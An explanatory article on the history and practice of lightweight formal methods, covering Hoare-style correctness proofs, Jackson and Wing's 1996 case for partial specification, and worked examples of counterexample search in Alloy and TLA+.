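# Lightweight formal methods and partial specification

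## What are formal methods, and what did full correctness proofs demand?

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for describing what a computer system should do and checking whether it does. From the late 1960s, the field's ideal was the full correctness proof, which required a complete description of a program's required behaviour and a mathematical proof that the code meets it. Users of lightweight formal methods describe only some parts or properties of a system, usually those where a mistake would do most harm, and have a machine look for errors in that partial specification. Daniel Jackson and Jeannette Wing proposed this in 1996, largely on grounds of cost. Wing also co-wrote the 2024 paper that defined guaranteed-safe AI, a family of approaches that seek quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems. The same choice between specifying everything and specifying a part arises there.

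### A sorting routine and its specification

The code of a routine that sorts a list of numbers is its implementation. A formal specification describes, in a language with a mathematical meaning, what the routine must or may do. A property is a single claim about behaviour, such as "the output is in order", and a specification usually combines several. Wing, in *A Specifier's Introduction to Formal Methods* (1990), defined an implementation as correct with respect to a given specification if it satisfies that specification. The sorting routine is therefore correct only relative to what the specifier wrote down.

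Write a for the input list and b for the output. An obvious first attempt at a specification is

b[i] ≤ b[j] whenever i < j

and this is far too weak. A University of Washington lecture slide headed *Another classic mis-specification* contains a loop that meets it: for i from 1 to n, set the i-th element to i. The result is always in order and has nothing to do with the input. The specification therefore needs another clause, that b is a permutation of a: the same values, each the same number of times. (The counting matters. If the clause required only that the same values appear, a routine could turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 1, 2] and pass.) Some callers need more still. Someone who sorts a list by surname, having already sorted it by first name, wants people with equal surnames to stay in their earlier order, and that takes a harder clause again.

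Sorting is one of the best understood programming tasks, yet the first attempt at specifying it still goes wrong. A proof would not have helped, because the silly loop provably meets the order clause. Tony Hoare, the British computer scientist who did most to found the field, acknowledged this limit in *Retrospective* (2009), where he wrote that verification cannot protect against errors in the specification.

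Wing expected specifications for anything larger than sorting to be incomplete in practice. Specifiers leave some things open on purpose so that the programmer can choose data structures and algorithms. They also cannot foresee every situation in which the system will run, and they mostly work on unfinished drafts because customers change their minds.

### What testing, model checking and proof each establish

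A programmer tests the sorting routine by running it on [3, 1, 2], checking that the result is [1, 2, 3], and then trying some more lists. Each test provides evidence about the real code on a real machine, but only for that input. Edsger Dijkstra objected that testing can reveal the presence of bugs but never their absence.

Model checking starts from a model, a simplified formal description of the design that is separate from the code. A model of sorting could have a list as its state and, at each step, swap any two neighbours that are out of order, stopping when there are none. The state space is the set of all states the model can reach. An invariant is a property that must hold in every reachable state. In this model, "the current list is a permutation of the original" is an invariant because a swap never loses a value. A model checker explores the reachable states automatically to see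 whether the property ever fails. If it does, the tool prints a counterexample, the sequence of steps that leads to the failure.

Suppose the designer mistakenly writes a step that copies the smaller neighbour over the larger one instead of swapping them. A single step then turns [2, 1] into [1, 1], which violates the permutation invariant, and the checker reports the violation. If the specification contains only the order clause, the checker goes through every state and reports no violation, because the faulty model always stops with an ordered list.

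The exploration also has to end. Lists of length three with values from 1 to 3 give 27 starting points, but lists of length ten with values from 1 to 10 give ten billion. So the user often sets a scope, a limit on the size of the cases, and the result holds only for lists within it. The result is also only about the model, and the code may behave differently.

A proof covers lists of every length, and for the swapping model it is short. A swap preserves the permutation property, so the property holds after any number of swaps. The model stops only when no two neighbours are out of order, so the whole list is then in order. Each swap reduces the number of out-of-order pairs by exactly one, so the model must stop. A proof about the actual code would need the same argument and much more reasoning about array indices, the range of machine integers and memory.

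### Soundness, and what no machine can decide

An analysis is sound if, whenever it reports no violation, none exists. Testing is not sound in this sense, but a bounded check is sound within its scope. A proof is sound if its rules are sound, which must itself be proved.

Even with sound proof rules, no procedure can take any program and any claim about it and always answer correctly whether the claim holds. The notation {P} S {Q} means that if P holds before program S runs, and S finishes, then Q holds afterward. Suppose P is "true", which every state satisfies, and Q is "false", which no state satisfies. Then {true} S {false} holds exactly when S never finishes. A procedure that settled all such claims would therefore decide whether any given program ever halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

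Richer mathematics in P and Q brings a further obstacle. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) explains that a machine can list all the theorems of a proof system but, by a result of Alfred Tarski, no machine can list all the true statements of ordinary arithmetic. A sound proof system for arithmetic will therefore miss some truths, even with no programs in it. Toolmakers have to let the tool run forever on some inputs, ask a human for help, accept false alarms or missed errors, or restrict the language or the cases.

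### Floyd, Hoare and the programme of full proof

In *How can we reason about software?*, Leroy (2021) traces the subject to articles by Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Hoare in 1969. Turing suggested that the programmer supply "a number of definite assertions which can be checked individually", and tried this on a routine for factorials.

In *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, Floyd (1967) turned this into a formal method for flowcharts. The programmer attaches propositions to the connections between commands. Each command has a verification condition, and proving it guarantees that if the proposition on the way in is true, the one on the way out will be too. The correctness of the whole program then follows by induction on the number of steps. Floyd already saw that a machine might do much of this work. The programmer would write propositions for the entrances and one point in each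 innermost loop, and a program would fill in the rest and try to prove the conditions.

Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), moved the method from flowcharts to ordinary program text and introduced the notation that became {P} S {Q}. His example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving a quotient q and a remainder r:

r := x; q := 0; while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := 1 + q)

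The proof depends on finding an invariant for the loop, here x = r + y·q. It holds at the start, when r = x and q = 0. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds y to y·q, so the sum does not change. The loop ends only when r < y, and the invariant still holds then, as division requires. The formal proof takes twelve lines, and Hoare himself called it "excessively tedious".

If y is 0, the loop subtracts nothing and runs forever, but the theorem is still true because it only describes what holds if the program finishes. Logicians call this partial correctness. Total correctness also requires that the program finish. Apt and Olderog show that to prove this, one must assume y > 0, strengthen the invariant, and name a quantity, such as r, that decreases with every pass and cannot fall below zero.

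Advocates of correctness proofs had high hopes for them. *The Logic of Computer Programming* (Manna and Waldinger, 1977) opened with the Venus probe Mariner I, which went off course because of an error in a guidance program. Hoare estimated that testing often took more than half of a programming project's time. He looked forward to proofs that covered the program, its compiler and the hardware together, after which only the reliability of the electronics would limit confidence in the results.

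But full proofs also demanded a lot. Someone has to write the complete specification and find an invariant for every loop, and few invariants are as easy to find as x = r + y·q. The proof also has to cover termination, numeric overflow and running out of storage. For overflow and storage, Hoare already thought it probably better to prove only the conditional claim and let the machine give a warning if it hit a limit. He expected proving to be difficult even for very good programmers, and perhaps applicable only to quite simple designs.

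Hoare's 1969 rules did not cover arrays, subroutines, recursion or parallel execution, and researchers spent the next decades adding such features one at a time. In 1971, Hoare and Foley proved the correctness of Quicksort, a well-known sorting algorithm that Hoare had invented. The proof first required new rules for recursion. Their specification included the order and permutation clauses, and it also required the program to leave the array unchanged outside the stretch it was sorting. They discussed termination only briefly.

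### Z, VDM and model checking

Other researchers put their effort into the specification itself. The best-known notations were Z, from Oxford, and VDM, the Vienna Development Method, from IBM's Vienna laboratory. Both let a specifier build a system's state from sets, sequences and relations and describe each operation by what is true before and after it. Wing's *Hints to Specifiers* (1995) gives the example of an operation that removes an element from a sequence. A single equation describes the result, but not how to do the removal: the old sequence equals the new sequence with the returned element added at the end.

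A specification language need not be executable, which makes specifications pleasant to write but hard to check automatically. A specifier can state that for every x in one infinite set there is a y in another with some property, and no machine can check that by trying every case. Z and VDM users could learn a great deal from writing a specification, and Wing thought the greatest benefit often came from doing so. But to find out whether the specification had the consequences they intended, they generally had to prove that it did, with or without a theorem prover.

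Model checking, by contrast, trades generality for automation. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, invented it independently in the early 1980s. They restricted the models to finitely many states and the claims to a logic about how states follow one another in time. Within those limits, the procedure always finishes, needs no invariants from the user and produces a counterexample when a claim fails. It suited hardware, where it had its early successes, because a circuit has a fixed number of storage elements and therefore finitely many states. But each added bit doubles the number of possible states, so thirty bits allow about a billion. Model checking suited software less well because software uses lists and integers with no obvious maximum size.

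### The doubts of 1996

By the mid-1990s the software industry had grown enormously and had proved almost none of its code correct. Wing wrote in 1995 that nobody could yet completely specify an entire large software system, and that "it is better to specify something partially than not at all".

Hoare (1996) recalled in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* that in the 1970s it had been reasonable to predict that errors would severely limit the size of programs. Crude estimates put delivered software at one to ten errors per thousand lines, yet telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines. An analysis by Mackenzie had reliably attributed several thousand deaths to dependence on computers, but only ten or so of these came from software errors, most of them wrong doses in radiation treatment for cancer.

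He mostly credited ordinary engineering. Managers insisted on design reviews. Strict testing exposed bad working methods as well as bad code. Programmers also over-engineered their software. For example, in one kind of system, routines that scanned the tables in memory and reset suspicious entries had lengthened the time between crashes from hours to months. Research on proof had contributed indirectly, through structured programming and strict data types, but proof itself played a small direct part.

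Hoare argued that people use even general-purpose programs in stereotyped ways, so errors on the commonly used paths show up early and programmers fix them during debugging, and that the errors that remain hardly ever matter. Suppose that programmers find a hundred new errors a year, each so obscure that it would recur once in five thousand years. The code then contains about half a million such errors, and programmers who fixed every error they found would need a thousand years to cut the error rate by a fifth. Hoare called the extrapolation crude and the division into harmful and harmless errors a conjecture. The argument also assumes that nobody goes looking for the rare paths. By 2009 he was writing about hackers, who do look for them and reach vulnerabilities that he thought no reasonable test strategy could remove.

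Even in 1996 he made an exception for some parts of a system. Synchronisation, resource sharing and recovery from partial failure can contain timing errors that testing misses for years, until one of them causes a failure costing millions. He advised formal methods researchers to concentrate on these critical areas. He thought proof and model checking might by then be good enough for a skilled practitioner to occasionally catch such an error before it caused a failure, and that publishing one such catch would be a major milestone in the acceptance of formal methods.

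## What did Jackson and Wing propose in 1996?

Hoare gave that advice in March 1996. A month later, Jackson and Wing, both at Carnegie Mellon University, made a related case for ordinary software projects in *Lightweight formal methods*. Their article, of fewer than a thousand words, was part of a roundtable with sixteen contributors in the IEEE magazine *Computer*. In *An Invitation to Formal Methods*, the organiser, Saiedian (1996), stressed life-critical uses such as medical systems, air traffic control and space flight. Jackson and Wing were more concerned with "everyday software development", where they thought the point of a formal specification was to reduce the risk of serious design errors.

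### The argument from cost

Jackson and Wing began by arguing that mechanical analysis is the one benefit of formal methods that engineers cannot get in other ways. Programmers can think precisely about sets and functions without knowing Z, and the value of a clear shared notation comes more from its syntax than from its mathematical meaning. A diagramming tool can check the design diagram itself, for example that every box has a name and every arrow joins two boxes. But to find out by machine how the system will behave, an engineer needs a description with a mathematical meaning.

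Some evidence suggests that this understates the value of writing a specification. Easterbrook's lecture slides *How Much Formality?* (2003) reproduce figures from Crow and Di Vito's 1996 study of Space Shuttle requirements. Formal methods found 30 issues, seven of them major, while the existing process found four. People found more of the errors while writing the requirements formally than in the analysis afterwards, although the analysis found the subtler ones. Wing herself had thought that the greatest benefit often came from writing the specification. She and Jackson could answer that careful mathematics in ordinary prose would have exposed the same errors, but the Shuttle figures don't show whether it would have.

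The rest of the argument is about money. Jackson and Wing said that a proof usually costs ten times as much as the specification, and that the specification alone is often more than a project can afford. Suppose a complete specification costs $200,000, the proof costs about $2 million, and the project has $50,000 for both. Even without the proof, the project is $150,000 short. They concluded that specification had to become much cheaper and that a machine had to do the analysis. They argued that companies would have no reason to adopt formal methods until the benefits came immediately, without a second large investment.

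They based the tenfold ratio on several decades of experience with interactive theorem provers, which check a proof while a person guides it, and gave no project figures. There was some evidence against their claim about the cost of specification. In *Formal Methods*, a survey published later that year, Clarke, Wing and colleagues (1996) reported IBM's estimate that formal methods had cut the total development cost of one new software release by 9%. The survey also described an air traffic information system for London, running on nearly 100 computers, which the British firm Praxis had delivered in 1992. Formal methods were an integral part of its development. Anthony Hall of Praxis, who also contributed to the roundtable, had written about the project a month before it. In *Papers on Formal Methods*, he summarises the lesson as better quality at no extra cost.

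The two projects show that a specification can pay for itself, but not that a typical manager in 1996 could count on it, because companies tend to publish their successes and both of these companies had access to unusual expertise. Neither project proved all of its code correct, so they provide no evidence about the tenfold ratio.

### Four kinds of partiality

Jackson and Wing recommended "partiality" in language, modelling, analysis and composition. They gave hardly any examples, but a file-sharing service can illustrate the idea. Its folders sit inside other folders, and each user may open only some of them.

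Partiality in language means giving up some expressive power so that a machine can analyse what people write. Specifiers would lose the ability to make claims about infinite sets, as they can in Z. A smaller language for the file service might allow only statements about folders, users and the relations between them, and a machine could then try every arrangement of a few folders and users. Jackson and Wing complained that people had judged specification languages mainly by how much they could express. Tools added later to such a language can usually do only weak checks such as type checking, which detects a user written where a folder belongs but not a folder that has ended up inside itself. Jackson and Wing thought it "surely a mistake" to treat a specification language as a general mathematical notation. They named Larch, a family of languages that Wing had helped to develop, as one of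 the few designed for tools from the start.

Partiality in modelling means choosing which details are worth the effort of specifying. Someone specifying the file service might describe permissions and the moving of folders, where a mistake could expose private files, and leave out file contents, screen layout and billing. Jackson and Wing saw no point in starting a specification until its writers knew what it was for, which risks it should reduce and where it would inevitably fall short.

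Suppose the specification requires that no folder ever be inside itself, directly or through other folders. The specifier forbids moving a folder into itself but forgets to forbid moving it into its subfolders. If folder A contains folder B, a user can then move A into B, leaving each inside the other. A machine can find this error by trying every case with three folders. Each folder has either no parent or one of the three as its parent, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 arrangements, some of them already illegal. There are nine possible moves, so the machine has at most 576 cases to try. If it found no error, there could still be one that needs four folders.

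Jackson and Wing accepted that gap and called their approach partial analysis. No tool can always give the right answer about a sufficiently expressive language, so every tool must give up some ability. Since most specifications contain errors, they preferred to detect errors reliably, even if that meant losing the ability to find proofs. This preference depends heavily on how common errors are. If nine draft specifications in ten are wrong, a tool that can only confirm the correct ones helps with one draft in ten. People learn something when they fail to find a proof, but they often can't tell whether the claim is false or the proof is just difficult.

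Partiality in composition follows from the other choices, because a large system will need several partial specifications that must be combined. Suppose one specification of the file service covers permissions and another covers storage, including a rule that users can restore a deleted file for thirty days. Ann deletes a file, Ben loses access to its folder the next day, and then Ann restores the file. Neither specification settles whether Ben can open it, because the permissions specification doesn't cover restored files and the storage specification doesn't cover permissions. A tool could therefore pass both and miss the problem. Specification languages mostly helped people build a whole out of separate parts, as one joins an engine to a gearbox, but these two specifications are overlapping descriptions of the same service. Jackson and Wing offered no solution for combining such views,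 which they admitted was "not well understood" and had minimal support from existing languages.

A project can be partial in one of these ways and not in the others. In *On the Need for Practical Formal Methods* (1998), Heitmeyer describes how the chipmaker AMD hired experts to verify the microcode for floating-point division on a new processor. AMD limited the work to one small, risky part of the processor, much as Jackson and Wing advised, but the experts used a theorem prover and completed a fairly deep proof in nine weeks. Heitmeyer considered this relatively cheap, partly because AMD could reuse the algorithm in later chips.

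### Is this only testing?

Critics could say that an analysis that can miss errors is a kind of testing, since Dijkstra had complained that tests cannot show the absence of bugs. Jackson and Wing argued that the main trouble with testing is that "it fails to show their presence", meaning the presence of bugs. Conventional tests sample a minute proportion of the possible cases, while a model checker can exhaust an enormous state space.

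Suppose two programs of twelve steps each run side by side and share some data, and exactly one ordering of their steps corrupts it. There are 2,704,156 possible orderings, so a tester who tries a thousand at random has about one chance in 2,700 of finding the bad one. A model checker can explore states instead of individual orderings, and many orderings pass through the same states. Each program can be at any of 13 points, which gives only 169 combinations of positions, though each may occur with several values of the shared data. Unless the data can take a great many values, the checker will visit every reachable state very quickly.

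Better evidence came from hardware. In the same roundtable, Dill and Rushby's *Acceptance of Formal Methods* (1996) discussed cache-coherence protocols, which keep several processors' local copies of the same data consistent. Engineers can shrink the description of such a protocol to four processors, one line of cache and two data values. That still leaves many millions of states, but a model checker can go through all of them, whereas simulation covers the full-sized system very incompletely. Researchers had used this method to find errors in the protocols of two computer interconnection standards, FutureBus+ and the Scalable Coherent Interface. Many of the formal verification groups at chip and computer companies had begun by finding subtle design errors that months of simulation had missed. Dill and Rushby wrote that model checking and simulation both find some bugs and miss others.

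The reply is convincing about finding errors in a design, but the original objection stands. Jackson and Wing conceded that a clean result proves little and argued only that this matters less than people think. How much it matters depends on the decision. A team still sketching a protocol gains a lot from each counterexample and loses little if one error survives, but a team deciding whether a radiation machine is ready for patients needs to know how far a clean result rules out errors.

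The comparison is also uneven because a model checker never runs the code. A programmer can misread a perfect design, and only tests or some other check on the code will catch the mistake. The comparison is therefore a good argument for checking designs before testing code, but a poor one for skipping the tests. Jackson and Wing didn't propose skipping them.

### The rest of the roundtable

Dill and Rushby came closest to the same position. They asked why formal methods had caught on in hardware but not in software, and concluded that in hardware the methods had become worth the money. Validating a new microprocessor typically took as much labour as designing it, and a division error in Intel's Pentium had cost more than $400 million. They observed that a tool that finds a bug impresses engineers more than one that "simply blesses a design", because a company can put a price on every bug.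 They also wanted researchers to work on the hardest problems. In chips, verification had concentrated on the circuits that control events because these are much harder to debug than the circuits that carry data.

Dill and Rushby viewed proof more favorably than Jackson and Wing did, and the successes they listed include a theorem-proving project on the microcode of avionics processors. They also acknowledged that hardware is easier to verify than software. It generally has no pointers or unbounded loops, and designers reuse a small number of basic elements, so learning to verify one of them helps many times over. Manufacturing a faulty chip is also very expensive. These differences weaken the hardware record as evidence for a proposal about everyday software, and Dill and Rushby expected similar success only in "selected software applications".

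Cliff Jones, who helped create VDM, called for "formal methods light". In the rigorous style he had long taught with VDM, developers write a formal specification, write down the main steps of the argument that their design meets it, and work out a full proof only where they doubt a step. Jones saved effort on proof while keeping an expressive language for human readers, whereas Jackson and Wing restricted the language so that a machine could do the checking. If a developer is confident in a wrong step, Jones's approach relies on another person to notice the error, while an automatic tool searches for a counterexample whether or not anyone has doubts.

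Hall had been attacking exaggerated claims for formal methods since 1990. He summarises his article *Seven Myths of Formal Methods* as challenging the beliefs that formal methods can guarantee perfect software, work by proving programs correct, benefit only highly critical systems, and increase development costs. He therefore agreed with Jackson and Wing that proof was not the main point, but he was much more optimistic about what specification already delivered.

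### Retreat or pragmatic compromise

In 1996, Jackson and Wing said that most projects should stop trying to prove full correctness. The proposal looks like a retreat from that ideal, but they called it radical only in departing from a "dogmatic view of formal methods" that had lost touch with mainstream software development. They said such "pragmatic compromise" was hardly new in engineering more broadly.

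For everyday software, Jackson and Wing's description is more accurate than "retreat". Almost no commercial project had a full proof to give up, as Hoare had just pointed out, and the practical alternative to a partial specification was usually no formal specification at all. A team that had relied on reviews and tests would gain assurance by adding a partial specification. "Retreat" fairly describes the field's ambitions, since a bounded search, however useful, cannot provide what Floyd and Hoare wanted.

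Jackson and Wing considered the cost of full verification prohibitive except in safety-critical work. They did not say that such work always needs a full proof, and they gave no rule for deciding which software is safety-critical. Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI are concerned with systems whose failure could do great harm, so they could accept everything in the 1996 article and still ask for proofs.

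The article ends by comparing a surgical laser with a lightbulb. The laser produces less power and covers a smaller area, but it uses its energy more efficiently and has a more dramatic effect. The comparison assumes the surgeon knows where to point the laser. Jackson and Wing told specifiers to identify the risks first but did not explain how. An automatic tool can't find an error in a part of the system that nobody thought worth describing.

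### What happened to the term

Jackson kept using the phrase but narrowed it. In *Lightweight Formal Methods*, written for a conference talk, Jackson (2001) listed two elements: a small modelling language and a fully automatic analysis that can run simulations and find errors. Alloy, the language and tool he developed, has both. In *Software Abstractions*, his book about Alloy, he wrote that modellers should build their models incrementally, guided by their own sense of what matters most and where the risks are greatest, and use automated tools to find flaws early. He does not mention the problem of combining partial specifications in either description.

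Others used the word differently. For Heitmeyer, a technique was light-weight if its users needed no advanced mathematical training or theorem-proving skill. She included automated consistency checkers, which look for errors such as missing cases and circular definitions. She thought model checkers only partly qualified, since users had to state properties in a difficult logic and sometimes got counterexamples thousands of states long. A complete specification could also suit her purposes. She praised a tabular notation that Lockheed engineers had used to write all the requirements for an aircraft's flight program of more than 230,000 lines of code.

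Easterbrook distinguished the selective use of existing formal methods from new methods that let specifiers leave some predicates unevaluated. Kuhn, Craigen and Saaltink (2003) stayed closer to the 1996 article and defined the approach as simplified specification with automated analysis. Ruchkin (2013) remarked in notes from a discussion of formal methods that people used "lightweight" very informally. The group suggested that weight could depend on which stages of development use formal methods, which parts of the product they cover, or which people have to see them.

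In *Towards Classification of Lightweight Formal Methods*, Zamansky, Spichkova and colleagues (2018) tried to classify lightweight formal methods. They searched Google Scholar for titles containing the phrase, found 36 entries, and kept 14 papers after removing unpublished work and papers about education. They checked which of the four partialities each paper displayed. They credited the four to Jackson's 2001 talk, but all four are in the 1996 article.

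Two of the four kinds of partiality also changed meaning between Jackson and Wing's paper and Zamansky and colleagues' account. In 1996, partial analysis was a response to languages that remain undecidable even when designed to be tractable. Zamansky and colleagues describe it as restricting the language until analysis becomes decidable or tractable, which is close to what Jackson and Wing called partiality in language. Zamansky and colleagues describe partiality in composition as using formal methods alongside other descriptions without a precise link between them. They treat the missing link as a way to save effort, whereas Jackson and Wing had presented it as an unsolved problem.

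Zamansky and colleagues write that 7 of the 14 papers in their review use Alloy, but their table lists 8. Several of these papers explain "lightweight" only by pointing to Alloy. In the table, they classify 12 papers as partial in analysis, 8 in modelling, 1 in language and none in composition, with some papers counted twice. The count for composition depends somewhat on the sorting, because they describe one security paper as taking a "compositional approach" but classify it under modelling. Their search also found only papers with the phrase in their titles, so the counts reflect how researchers used the label and cannot show how often engineers worked this way.

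Zamansky and colleagues concluded that cost-effectiveness is the real motive for lightweight methods and that the partialities follow from it. They proposed asking when in development to use a formal method, on which parts, how rigorously, and with which people. Two of their three worked examples are tools that cover a whole system design and hide the mathematics from the user. Those tools are light in Heitmeyer's sense, but they don't limit the description to the riskiest parts. Engineers at Amazon later extended the label to checks on the running code of ShardStore, a storage system.

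The label spread faster than the practice. Bowen (2025), who also contributed to the 1996 roundtable, still described formal methods in his slides as "little used in practice" outside safety and security.

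## How do Alloy and TLA+ find errors in a partial specification?

When the 1996 article appeared, Jackson was already building a tool of this kind, Nitpick, with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon. It read specifications in a small subset of Z and searched them for counterexamples. In *Elements of style*, Jackson and Damon (1996) tried it on the design of a word processor's style mechanism. They wrote down the design and some properties they expected of it, and Nitpick checked every possible case within fixed bounds until it found one in which a property failed.

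At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jackson later developed Alloy out of Nitpick. TLA+ came separately from the work of Leslie Lamport, who is best known for his research on distributed systems. With either one, an engineer describes part of a design in logic and a computer searches for a counterexample. Alloy is best at finding errors in how things are arranged, such as a network split in two, while TLA+ is best at finding errors in the order of events.

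### From Nitpick to Alloy

Jackson (2019) recalled in *Alloy* that existing model checkers were ideal for finding rare timing errors among components with simple states, but gave little help with trees, tables and graphs. To check whether a chain of friends connects two users of a social network, for example, a modeller typically had to program the search by hand. The modeller could state the question briefly in Z, but Z had no comparable automatic analysis. In the slides *alloy*, Jackson, Shlyakhter and Sridharan (2003) credited Z for the notation and the model checker SMV for the style of analysis, which they summed up as "counterexamples, not proof".

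Nitpick's language was hard to write because it had no way to say "for every" or "for some". Jackson (2000), in *Automating First-Order Relational Logic*, gives the example of stating that everybody likes a winner. In Nitpick's style this became

`Winner.~(Un \ likes) = {}`

which means that the set of people who fail to like some winner is empty. He conceded that this "did not win many admirers". The Alloy version is longer and much easier to read:

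`all p: Person | all w: Winner | w in p.likes`

Nitpick could also handle only about five relations, even with ways of skipping cases, because the number of combinations grows so quickly. A relation is a set of pairs, such as who likes whom. With a scope of 3, meaning at most three objects of each type, there are nine possible pairs of people and therefore 2⁹ = 512 possible "likes" relations. Five relations of that size have about 35 trillion combinations.

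In *An Intermediate Design Language and its Analysis*, Jackson (1998) translated the question into a formula over yes/no variables and gave it to an existing solver instead of listing the cases. This let him analyse problems about ten times as large. But the solver used hill climbing, which starts from a guess and repeatedly improves it. It could get stuck and miss a counterexample within the scope, and if there was no counterexample it ran forever. By 2000 the Alloy Analyzer, the tool that checks Alloy models, worked best with solvers that search systematically. When such a solver finishes without finding a counterexample, there is none within the scope. The new tool easily handled ten relations in a scope of 3, and sometimes twenty or more.

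### A ring that need not be a ring

Suppose a designer wants the machines in a network to pass messages around a ring. The specification has three rules: each node has exactly one successor, each has exactly one predecessor, and no node is its own successor. The designer believes that these rules force all the nodes into a single ring. In Alloy, the rules and the claim take four lines:

```
sig Node { succ: one Node }
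fact { all n: Node | one succ.n and n.succ != n }
assert OneRing { all n: Node | Node in n.^succ }
check OneRing
```

The first line introduces a set of nodes and a relation, `succ`, that gives each node one successor. The dot means "follow the relation", forwards in `n.succ`, which is the successor of n, and backwards in `succ.n`, which is the set of nodes whose successor is n. The `fact` contains the other two rules. The `assert` contains the claim that every node can reach every node, where `^` means "follow the relation one or more times". The last line runs the Analyzer, which looks for a case that obeys the rules and breaks the claim.

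The designer gave no scope, so the Analyzer uses its default of 3. A single node has no legal successor. Two nodes can only point at each other, which makes a ring, and three nodes can only form a ring, in either direction. The Analyzer therefore finds no counterexample, although the claim is false.

With `check OneRing for 4`, Alloy finds a counterexample. Nodes A and B point at each other, as do C and D. Every rule holds, but the network is in two pieces. The designer needs another rule or a different design. Evidence from actual projects is needed to show how often real errors lie just beyond the scope checked, as this one did.

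The rules also show how a specification can be partial in Alloy. Jackson pointed out that an Alloy model with no constraints allows everything and each constraint removes some cases, whereas a program with no code does nothing and each added line makes more behaviour possible. Four nodes allow sixteen arrows, counting arrows from a node to itself, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible successor relations. The rule of one successor leaves 256 of these, the rule of one predecessor leaves 24, and the ban on self-pointing leaves 9. Of the nine, six are single rings and three consist of two separate pairs. The designer can stop after any of these rules and analyse the model as it stands.

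### How the solver searches

Alloy passes the solver a satisfiability (SAT) problem, which is to determine whether a formula built from true/false variables with "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by some setting of those variables. Qadir and Hasan (2013), in *Applying Formal Methods to Networking*, note that SAT is intractable in theory but that solvers handle most practical instances efficiently.

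For the ring, each of the sixteen possible arrows becomes a variable, such as AB, which is true if A points to B. The ban on self-pointing sets AA, BB, CC and DD to false, which reduces the 65,536 candidates to 4,096. The rule that A has exactly one successor means that at least one of AB, AC and AD is true and that no two of them are. The other rules look similar.

The claim takes more work because it involves paths of any length. A reaches C in at most two steps if AC is true, if AB and BC are both true, or if AD and DC are both true. Self-arrows add nothing. The Analyzer builds such a formula for every pair of nodes, then doubles the maximum length from two steps to four, which is enough for four nodes. Finally, it negates the claim, so that a solution is a case in which some node cannot reach another.

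Suppose the solver sets AB to true. A may have only one successor, so AC and AD must be false. B may have only one predecessor, so CB and DB must also be false. Suppose it then sets BA to true. By the same reasoning, BC, BD, CA and DA are false, and the only arrows left for C and D are CD and DC. The solver has found the two separate pairs after two choices, without checking most of the 65,536 candidates individually. If a choice leads to a contradiction, the solver goes back and tries the opposite value. To report that no counterexample exists, it must rule out every branch in this way, which usually takes longer than finding a counterexample.

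The three split networks differ only in whether A is paired with B, C or D. Renaming the nodes turns any one of them into the others, so checking one is enough. Jackson, Jha and Damon (1996) used this idea to speed up checking in *Faster Checking of Software Specifications by Eliminating Isomorphs*. Alloy adds constraints that rule out many of the renamed copies before the solver starts. For the ring, one could require that A's successor be B. That leaves three of the nine arrangements, one split network and two rings, so both shapes are still checked. The engine behind later versions of Alloy, which Torlak and Jackson describe in *Kodkod*, detects such symmetries itself. In *Alloy meets TLA+*, Macedo and Cunha (2016) found that removing renamed copies cut the number of starting states in a model of hotel room locks from 18,960 to 520.

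### When a clean result means nothing

A check also finds no errors if the rules contradict each other, because no case obeys them all, so none can violate the claim. Heaven and Russo, in *Enhancing the Alloy Analyzer with Patterns of Analysis*, give the example of a specification which says that every employee has a project, that employees in a pool have no project, and that someone is in the pool. No company can satisfy all three rules, so any claim the user checks will pass. If the user asks whether there can be an employee outside the pool, the Analyzer finds no example and suggests that the request may be inconsistent, although the contradiction is in the specification.

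The usual safeguard is to ask for an example before checking any claim. In Alloy, the command `run {} for 4` searches for any case that obeys the rules. If the designer of the ring had accidentally made the rules contradictory, the command would have found nothing.

Jackson wrote that his group had underestimated this use of the tool. While modelling how web browsers track where a request came from, he missed that his rules allowed a request to be part of the response to itself. The Analyzer produced such a case, and he added a constraint. He argued that designs fail more often because nobody knew the right specification than because they violate one, and that odd examples help people discover what they forgot to require. This partly answers the worry that an automatic tool can't find errors in what nobody described. An example can prompt a designer to think of a missing rule about elements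 already in the model, but it can't prompt anyone to think of a power failure if the model has no power supply.

### TLA+ and a shared counter

TLA+ is built around a notion of time, which Alloy's original language lacked. Lamport published the underlying logic, the Temporal Logic of Actions, in 1994 and a book on the language in 2002. A TLA+ specification describes the sequences of states a system may go through. Its two main parts are a formula for the initial states and a next-step relation, which defines which states may follow a given state.

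Suppose two processes share a counter that starts at 0, and each is supposed to add one to it. Each process reads the counter into a private variable and later writes back that value plus one. When both have finished, the counter should be 2. In TLA+ the writing step for a process p looks like this:

```
Write(p) == /\ pc[p] = "write"
            /\ count' = tmp[p] + 1
            /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![p] = "done"]
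            /\ tmp' = tmp
```

A name without a prime refers to the state before the step, and a name with a prime refers to the state after it. The symbol `/\` means "and". The step can happen only when p is ready to write. It sets the counter to p's private value plus one, marks p as done, and leaves the private values unchanged. The specification has a similar formula for reading. In each step allowed by the next-step relation, one of the two processes reads or writes.

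TLC, the best-known model checker for TLA+, starts from the initial state and computes every state one step away, then every state two steps away, and so on, ignoring states it has already seen. This order is called breadth-first search. For the counter it goes as follows:

| Steps taken | New states | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Nothing |
| 1 | 2 | One process has read 0 |
| 2 | 3 | Both have read 0, or one has finished before the other began |
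| 3 | 4 | One has finished and the other has read either 0 or 1 |
| 4 | 3 | Both have finished |

That makes 13 distinct states. The counter is 2 in two of the three final states and 1 in the third. TLC prints the run that leads to the third state. In that run, the first process reads 0, the second reads 0, the first writes 1, and the second writes 1, so one of the two additions is lost.

TLC checks all the states at one distance from the start before it goes further, so no run shorter than the one it reports can break the property. When several processors share the search, they follow this order less strictly, and the reported run may be slightly longer than necessary. An engineer can see the mistake in a four-step run at a glance, whereas Heitmeyer had complained of counterexamples thousands of states long.

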